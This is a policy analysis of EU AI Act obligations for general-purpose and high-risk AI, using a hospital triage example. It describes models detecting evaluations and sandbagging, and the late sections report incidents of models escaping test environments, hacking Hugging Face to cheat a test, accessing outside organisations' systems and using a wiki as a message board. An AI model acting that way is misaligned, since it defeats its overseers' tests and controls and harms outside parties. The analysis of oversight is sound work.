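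The law is less clear about a model that the company never releases. Article 2(1)(a), which sets out which providers the Act covers, includes anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also includes anyone who puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for one's own use, but it does not use that phrase for models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research and prototyping models. Together, these provisions suggest that a purely internal model falls outside the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

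The European Commission reads the law more broadly. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a company as having placed its own model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Pistillo points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines even give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market.

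Pistillo has doubts about reading "placing on the market" that broadly, because it would then mean almost the same as "putting into service". He finds another argument more persuasive. To get much work out of a frontier model, a company has to connect it to tools, data and an interface, which makes the model part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market once staff start using that system. A model never built into a system would remain outside the Act until release, but few useful models would be in that position.

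This argument has limits, some of which Pistillo sets out. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A company using a model to design its next one could claim that exemption, but whether it applies might depend on whether commercial AI development counts as scientific research. The Act probably also exempts research and testing before internal use begins. It is also unclear what counts as use "in the Union". If an American company gave a model only to its staff in California but its European office used the results, the Act's rule on foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU might apply.

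The Commission's position is strongest when staff in Europe use an unreleased model for ordinary business, and weakest when a company uses the model abroad and only for AI research, one of the uses that Pistillo considers potentially concerning. A recital is also weak support for an obligation that the articles do not state clearly. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, avoids the problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on the question or legislators amend the Act, a company that wants to keep a model outside the rules has a reasonable argument.

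### Companies decide how much risk is acceptable

The Code does not set a maximum level of risk, so two companies with equally capable models could set different limits. One might withhold any model that could break into a small firm's network unaided, while the other might withhold only models that could break into a hospital's. Both could comply with the Code if each adequately justified its limit and kept to it.

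There are good reasons for leaving this to companies, at least for now. The chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack is very hard to estimate, and the Code accepts ratings such as "moderate" where no number is available. A legal limit based on such ratings would be hard to enforce, and one based on today's tests could soon be out of date. Companies also face limits on what they can decide. Their tiers must be measurable, their frameworks must be at least state of the art, and the AI Office sees their reasoning. Because following the Code does not prove compliance, the AI Office could still find that a company had tolerated too much risk.

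But the AI Office can hold a company to its framework only if the framework is specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, and the commitments were often so vague that the researchers struggled to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks that companies give the AI Office may also contain more detail than the published ones.

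The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities with the harm it could do in the real world. This matters under the Code because a tier based on capability shows whether a risk is acceptable only if somebody has worked out what the capability could lead to. The report also cites a study that found companies' earlier voluntary promises were weakest on protecting model parameters from theft. The Code makes this protection a specific commitment for signatories.

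Some companies have since adapted their policies to the new rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Code and California's law. The document makes OpenAI's approach easier to compare with the Code, but OpenAI still sets the limits itself and uses its own Preparedness Framework to define and manage the most serious risks.

Little published research compares companies' practices with the final Code's requirements. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the third draft and was published the day after the final version. Outsiders may also have trouble making the comparison themselves, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive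 commercial information.

### Whether the tests can be trusted

Even a sensible limit is of little use if the company cannot tell when a model has reached it. Companies rely heavily on tests for this, but a model may detect that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly ("sandbagging"). The Code lists a model's ability to detect when it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, and its definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms.

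Hidden abilities are probably easier to detect than a tendency to deceive users or resist being shut down. To look for hidden abilities, testers can retrain the model to do its best on dangerous tasks, give it better tools and compare its results with those of similar models. The Code requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods of this kind. But retraining could change the tendencies that testers want to observe. To study those, they need a test that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and more capable models may be better at spotting the difference.

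Results can also be unreliable for simpler reasons. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering the Code's four mandatory risks. They rewrote each item in several ways, trying to keep the underlying harm the same, and placed it in a simulated work situation with documents, earlier messages and pressure to complete the task. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points on a 100-point scale when they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of averaging its responses.

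Some of that drop is inevitable, since the worst of several scores is almost always below their average. A human reviewer also judged that only 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm. The study did not measure whether models recognised the tests, so it cannot show how much recognition affects their behaviour, but it does show how much a company's choice of method can change the result. The Code requires companies to explain how they scored their tests but does not specify whether to report the average or the worst case. For a risk such as help with a biological weapon, the worst case seems more relevant, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until the model answers.

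The index also gives some reason not to treat a company's signature as evidence that its models are safe. Anthropic and Mistral both signed the whole Code, but Anthropic's models scored 73.5 overall and Mistral's 17.9. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which is not on the list of signatories, scored 59.3. These scores do not measure legal compliance, and some of the models tested may not count as posing systemic risk.

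The Code includes several measures to deal with models recognising tests. Test results must be a reliable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Testers must also have suitable access to the model's internal workings and to its written reasoning, where it might reveal that it suspects a test. Checking the written reasoning works only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. According to the Code, it may not, and filtering the training data is one way to reduce this problem.

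Companies must also monitor their models after release, when the models are in real use and there is no test for them to detect. Monitoring could reveal repeated small deceptions or biased triage rankings, because these failures happen often enough to notice. It offers much less protection against a biological attack, because the first case could be the disaster that the tests were meant to prevent.

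## When a general-purpose model is built into a high-risk system in the EU

The Code of Practice lets a developer conclude that a model's tendency to rate women's chest pain as less urgent is not a systemic risk. The AI Act can still cover that fault through its rules on high-risk systems, which apply to the finished product. Most of the duties under those rules fall on the software company that sells the triage assistant, and some fall on the hospital. The model's developer mainly has to supply information. None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

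### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain both with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission still listed them as a draft when it began enforcing other parts of the Act in August.

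The first route covers products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. In one of the European Commission's examples, AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

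The second route is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. A use that is not on the list does not make a system high-risk by this route. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation.

A small difference in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, includes a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about whether a particular person qualifies for care benefits. That chatbot is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. A chatbot that only gives the official facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. Both chatbots could use the same model, and the model itself would not be high-risk, because Article 6 classifies only AI systems.

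The exemption in the second example comes from Article 6(3). It covers Annex III systems that, for example, perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improve work that a person has already finished. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that assesses patients from their health records probably profiles them.

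A company cannot avoid the high-risk label by adding a human check, such as requiring a nurse to confirm each ranking, because the European Commission treats human oversight as something a high-risk system must have. Splitting the product into one module that summarises notes and another that sorts patients would not avoid the label either, since the Commission would assess them together as a single system.

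### The triage assistant as a product

The Annex III entry on triage is oddly worded. It literally covers systems that set priorities in the "dispatching" of patient triage systems, but triage systems are not dispatched. The Commission gives clearer examples. A tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, while tools for scheduling appointments or managing beds fall outside the entry.

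The assistant in the hospital example also weighs symptoms, which probably makes it a medical device. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that EU law requires an outside check for all but the lowest-risk devices. If the assistant needs one, it is high-risk by the Annex I route.

Annex III may then apply as well, but this is less certain. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once. But under the draft, providers are also to use Annex III where the Annex I route "is not applicable", which makes Annex III sound like a fallback. The Omnibus contains a rule for systems that both annexes cover, so its drafters evidently thought a system could fall under both. The answer affects whether a public hospital must assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights, and when the duties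 begin, since Annex III systems have the earlier deadline. A cautious company would prepare for the earlier date.

The Act applies to the software company, as the assistant's provider, and to the model's developer, even if they are based outside the EU. The software company must identify and reduce risks to patients, use suitable data, and write technical documentation and instructions. The product must keep logs, allow staff to oversee it, and be accurate, robust and secure. According to a consultation text reproduced by CPME (2025), the association of European doctors, the company must also run a quality-management system and put the product through a conformity assessment before sale.

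A conformity assessment is a check that the product meets the legal requirements. For a medical device, it forms part of the check that device law already requires. The maker of a simpler tool that sorts the queue and is not a medical device can carry out the assessment itself, without an outside assessor. The Omnibus also lets smaller companies submit technical documentation in a simplified form.

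### What the model's developer must hand over

Annex XII sets the minimum content of the documentation that Article 53 makes the developer give to companies building on its model:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable-use policy, licence, release date and means of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
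- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model;
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it.

The list does not include test results, for emergency patients or anyone else. But Article 53 also requires more generally that the documentation give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act, though the developer can protect its trade secrets. A developer that knew its model rated the same symptoms differently for men and women would struggle to argue that this was not a limitation, but a developer that had never tested for this would have nothing to disclose.

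Article 25(4) also requires both companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added "AI model" to the list of supplies that need such an agreement. It also made breaches punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

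This arrangement works poorly for open models. Article 25(4) exempts people who publish free, open-source tools and components from the written agreement requirement, but it does not exempt those who publish general-purpose models. Article 53 excuses most open-source developers from documenting their models for other companies. A company that downloads such a model may therefore have no right to the Annex XII information, yet still need a written agreement with a developer that does not know the company exists. The model's licence might count as the agreement, but open-source licences typically do not oblige the developer to provide any help.

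### What the hospital must do

Once the high-risk duties apply, the hospital must use the assistant according to its instructions and assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative. The hospital must also monitor how the assistant performs, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell staff that it is using the assistant. If it suspects a danger to patients, it must stop using the assistant and inform the software company and the national authority.

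Monitoring is the most important of these duties for catching the fault in the example. A hospital that compared rankings with later diagnoses might notice that women with heart attacks had waited longer than men. It could do this without knowing anything about the model, but it would need enough cases and someone assigned to make the comparison.

Two more duties apply only to Annex III systems. The hospital must tell patients that it uses the system in decisions about them. A public hospital, or a private one providing a public service, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. In this assessment, it must describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The Omnibus allows the hospital to refer to its data-protection assessment for parts of this instead of repeating them.

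Under Article 25(1), a hospital can also become a provider without intending to. This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one, for example by retraining the assistant on its own records in a way that changes how it ranks patients. It also happens if the hospital changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

### When staff use a general chatbot

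Suppose that, instead of the hospital buying a triage assistant, its nurses paste admission notes into a general chatbot whose terms forbid medical triage, and see patients in the order it suggests.

A chatbot may already be high-risk even if its terms of use forbid high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's draft, such a ban does not exempt a company whose marketing or examples promote the forbidden use. If the chatbot's website showed a nurse using it to rank patients, the chatbot company would be the provider of a high-risk system, and a hospital that used it would be the deployer.

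The draft also says that if a company presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Model developers could therefore fall under the high-risk rules because of their own chatbots, even if they have never designed a medical product. This approach is open to challenge because the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", while the draft treats foreseeability as evidence of intended purpose.

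If the chatbot company clearly excluded triage in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk when the hospital gets it. Responsibility then depends on what the hospital did. If managers adopted the chatbot for triage, wrote a standard prompt and told staff to follow its rankings, the hospital has probably changed the system's purpose and become the provider. Article 25(1) expressly covers general-purpose systems, so the hospital cannot escape this role by arguing that the chatbot has many uses.

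The answer is much less clear if a few nurses did this on their own initiative, against hospital policy. Using a product against its terms looks more like misuse than giving it a new purpose, and Article 25 does not settle whether use alone is enough to change its purpose. On a narrow reading, nobody would be the provider of a high-risk triage system, even though the nurses were using software to set the order of patients. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could resolve this.

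A hospital that did become the provider would need technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a product it could not inspect. Normally the original provider must help the new one, and the Omnibus specifies that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital could try to claim the model documentation under Article 53 by arguing that its system now contains the model, but that documentation would not be enough for a conformity assessment. In practice, once the duties apply, a hospital that wants AI triage will have to buy a product made for triage.

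The exemption gives chatbot companies a good reason to forbid high-risk uses. Such a ban may discourage some hospitals, but it also leaves those that ignore it with the least information about the system they are using.

### When the developer sells the triage tool itself

In the second variation, the developer builds the triage assistant on its own model and sells it directly to the hospital. No information has to pass between companies, since one company is the provider of both the model and the system. The difficulty is working out who supervises it.

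The AI Office supervises the model in any case. Since the Omnibus, Article 75 also makes it the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The aim was to keep oversight of closely connected models and systems in one place. But the article makes exceptions for areas with their own regulators, including systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

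If the assistant is a medical device, a national authority supervises it because it is related to an Annex I product. If it only sorts the queue and is not a device, the AI Office supervises it. A developer that added clinical assessment to a sorting tool could therefore move the tool from the AI Office's supervision to a national authority's. The hospital stays under national supervision in both cases, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the developer.

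There is a reasonable case for this, because a medical-device authority knows how to judge clinical evidence, and a hospital's triage software should not escape that scrutiny because of who trained the model. But the same fault could then involve two authorities. If the assistant underrated women's chest pain, the national authority could act against the product, but only the AI Office could require changes to the model under the rules for general-purpose models. The exceptions also cover much of what people worry about most. For example, national authorities would usually also supervise a developer's own AI for judges or for the electricity supply.

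Where the AI Office supervises a high-risk system, the provider reports serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, either with a plan to use its investigative powers or with reasons for not doing so.

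### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law was published on 24 July. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties were due to start.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk classification, and did not release even a draft until May.

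| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model for companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Software company | Provider duties, if the assistant is high-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Software company | Provider duties, if it is high-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Developer and software company | Written agreement on information and access | Same dates as the provider duties |
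| Hospital | Oversight, monitoring and other deployer duties | Same dates as the provider duties |
| Software company and hospital | Support staff's understanding of AI | Already in force |

A system already on the market when its deadline arrives does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that sold one triage assistant in November 2027 could keep selling identical ones after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

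This exemption may be less useful for products built on someone else's model. Developers often replace their models and withdraw old ones. If a software company uses a model through an API, the supplier could change the most important part of the company's product, and a new model might well count as a significant change of design. A company that has downloaded a model could keep using the old version and so keep the exemption.

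Medical-device makers may get further relief. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), negotiators' central disputes included how to treat AI in products that already had their own safety laws. Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the machinery sector's own rules. They kept medical devices in the regime, but the Commission can now limit specific duties where device law gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties.

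### What applies to the hospital today

A hospital using the triage assistant in December 2026 has few duties under the AI Act. It must not use AI in ways the Act prohibits, and it must take measures to help its staff develop their knowledge of the AI they use. Before the Omnibus softened this second duty, the hospital would have had to ensure that staff knowledge was sufficient.

The Omnibus left most of the Act's transparency rules on schedule, and they have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT (2026) notes. If patients type their symptoms into a chatbot themselves, its provider must make sure they know they are dealing with AI. The rules do little for a patient whose notes a nurse enters into a ranking tool. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems will also apply only from the postponed dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

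Other laws fill part of the gap. If the assistant is a medical device, it must already comply with medical device law, including any outside check required before sale. Data-protection law covers the patients' records. Neither law was written for general-purpose models, but both apply to the hospital and its supplier now.

The software company can already demand the model documentation due under Article 53. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a dedicated channel for companies to report model developers that break the rules. But the separate duty to agree on information and technical access is one of the postponed rules. Until it applies, a company that needs more than the documentation has to negotiate for it.

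### Who should carry the duties

The high-risk rules show why system providers objected, during the AI Act negotiations, to being held responsible for faults in somebody else's model. Under Article 10, a provider whose system relies on a trained model must develop the system with training, validation and testing data that meets quality criteria. The maker of the triage assistant did not choose the model's training data and will probably never see it. Annex XII entitles the maker to learn what type of data the developer used and where it came from, but that is not enough to check whether the data represented women's symptoms properly.

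Article 10 could be read more narrowly, to cover only data that the software company itself uses, such as medical text for fine-tuning. The company could then meet the duty, but nobody would have to check the original training data against the high-risk criteria, because Article 53 requires the model's developer to describe its data without setting a quality standard for it.

Model developers reply that only the company selling the product knows its intended use, so only that company can test for it. Much of what the software company has to prove concerns the assistant's behaviour, which the company can observe. It can run thousands of past cases through the assistant, rerun them with only the patient's sex changed, and compare the rankings. If the results are bad and the company cannot correct them, it can choose not to sell the product.

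The Omnibus makes such testing easier. A new Article 4a allows developers, software companies and hospitals to process sensitive personal data, including health data, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. For developers and hospitals this is only a permission, so a developer can choose not to look for bias.

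The developers' argument is convincing about testing but weaker about what happens afterwards. The software company can only work around a bias that it finds. It may also miss rare failures that the developer has already seen with other customers, or that appear only after the developer updates the model, and it depends on the developer to report these. It makes sense for the software company to answer for how the assistant performs in triage, and for the developer to answer for what it knows, or could readily find out, about the model.

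The Act comes close to this division, but it gives the most protection to the wrong companies. The Omnibus lists what a supplier must hand over, including known failure modes and access for testing. That list applies when a company turns someone else's finished *system* into a high-risk one. A company that builds a product on someone else's *model*, the more usual arrangement, has to rely on Article 25(4), which leaves the details to the contract. A small medical-software firm buying access on a large developer's standard terms has little power to negotiate them. The new fines may help, but only if authorities are prepared to decide what information was "necessary".

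No company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so there is no compliance record to show how well this works. The European Parliament and Council reported, based partly on consultations, that delays in standards and national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also cited data showing that the old duty to train staff was most burdensome for smaller businesses. They gave no figures for either finding and did not separate companies that build on other firms' models from those that build their own. This is evidence that companies lacked standards and guidance, but it does not show how often model developers withhold information their customers need.

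## How the EU enforces the rules on model providers

The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties of companies that sell and use high-risk systems, but not those of model developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the developers' duties, with powers that range from asking a company questions to taking its model off the EU market. By 6 December it had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems. It had not publicly opened a formal case against anyone.

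Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data-protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce inconsistently, some with too few staff.

### How a case can start

The AI Office can look into a company on its own initiative, but outsiders can also prompt it to do so. The 60-member scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under Article 90, the panel must give reasons. An alert can justify the Commission examining a model without first exhausting written questions, but it does not oblige the Commission to act.

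Companies that build on a model can complain under Article 89. If the software company behind the triage assistant asked the developer about the model's limitations and got no answer, it could submit a complaint setting out the facts and the rule it thinks the developer broke. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that such complaints can cover Articles 53 to 55, so the company could also object to poor cybersecurity. It may hesitate because it depends on the developer for its product, and a detailed complaint could reveal who made it even though the AI Office promises confidentiality.

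The hospital has no equivalent right, because it does not build anything on the model. The European Commission offers a general complaint tool, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. People who work with a developer can use a separate whistleblower tool.

Many concerns will never become formal cases. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions with a provider, called "technical compliance dialogues", and may use its formal powers if these do not resolve the problem.

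### From questions to a recall

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must explain its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

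If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must consult the AI Board first. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This power matters because the Code of Practice otherwise leaves most testing to the company and evaluators it has chosen.

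Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Alarming written answers from the provider are not enough to justify such an order without that evaluation.

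A developer that runs its model on its own computers can carry out a recall quickly by cutting off customers in the EU. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot retrieve the copies and could do little more than stop distributing new ones.

Before ordering anything, the Commission can open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. It can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. For example, a developer whose model escaped during a test might commit to running future tests without internet access. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

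Article 94 also gives companies the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, under which an authority must give its reasons and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a response. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules on models or disobeying an order. It can also fine one for refusing access to a model or answering a request with false, incomplete or misleading information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Christoph gives a lower maximum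 of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. Three per cent of that is about $12.1 billion, or €10.7 billion at that year's average exchange rate of roughly $1.13 to the euro. Christoph's estimate for Alphabet is more than €9 billion. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026.

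The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is €15 million, which could ruin a small company. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30% of annual revenue. However, the Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. For large companies, the maximum is lower than under the EU's data-protection law (4% of turnover) or the Digital Services Act (6%), which regulates online platforms.

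### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, the AI Office cannot penalise a developer for failing to document a model it released in 2024, and a software company that built its triage assistant on that model cannot insist on the documentation. Even after that date, the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not require a provider to retrain an old model where that is impossible, or to recover lost information about training data at disproportionate cost, as long as the provider explains what is missing.

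The delay matters less for the most advanced models, because developers replace them often. It could still cause disputes about when an updated model counts as a new one. The guidelines do not normally treat a provider's update as a new model, so a company that had kept improving a model from early 2025 might argue that it still has until 2027 to comply.

### What the AI Office has done since August

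The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

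Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv that week. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, targeting those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

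Some of the most advanced developers were not on the August list, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This changed after a series of incidents. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

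The Commission's public statements became sharper as the incidents accumulated. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly when discussing specific incidents. On 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

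By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic too, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests to the most advanced providers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

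In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The EU was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that day that formal investigations could open as early as December. No formal proceedings, evaluation under Article 92, order or fine had been made public.

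Four months without a case is not unusually slow for the Commission. The duties of very large platforms under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office has so far requested information but has not published preliminary findings.

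### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. In remarks reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

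The Commission maintains that providers' duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

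The official's version is easier to defend as policy than as law. A company that lets a model attack strangers has clearly done more than run a private experiment. But the exemption covers testing before a model is on the market, and an escape does not obviously put it there. The Commission has a stronger case if the company was already selling the model it tested. Accounts differ on whether the models in the Hugging Face case were already on the market. Stan calls one of the two, Sol, OpenAI's flagship, while Euronews reported that the incidents occurred before the models were on the EU market.

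A second difficulty is timing, because the Hugging Face attack happened in July, before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's models had also escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act required. The duty to report existed in May, but the power to fine under Article 101 took effect only on 2 August. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine would be retroactive, and the Commission could reply that the failure to report continued after that date.

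A third incident happened closer to the period when the Commission has its full powers. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said the company had filed a report. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date could matter because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

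### Staff and money

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure from September of about 40 people in the AI safety unit, which is probably the same unit. That is slightly more than one person for each company that received a copyright request. The think tank Pour Demain, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many. The comparison is rough because other parts of the AI Office also work on these models.

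The Office can buy some outside expertise, and in 2025 the Commission put about €9 million of technical assistance out to tender to help assess risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. Money may not be the only constraint, however. Christoph considers independent evaluators who can assess frontier models even scarcer than the Office's own staff. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus has added many of the developers' own AI systems to the Office's workload.

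Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the resources, technical expertise and political backing to use them quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, has also said that enforcement falls short of what he would like.

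The Commission responds that it already has "everything in place". It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and can draw on the scientific panel. The adviser and the panel help it judge evidence, but they add few people to gather it. The panel told Virkkunen in October that leading developers had inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported. If so, an office that depends largely on companies' own reports will miss some of the information it most needs.

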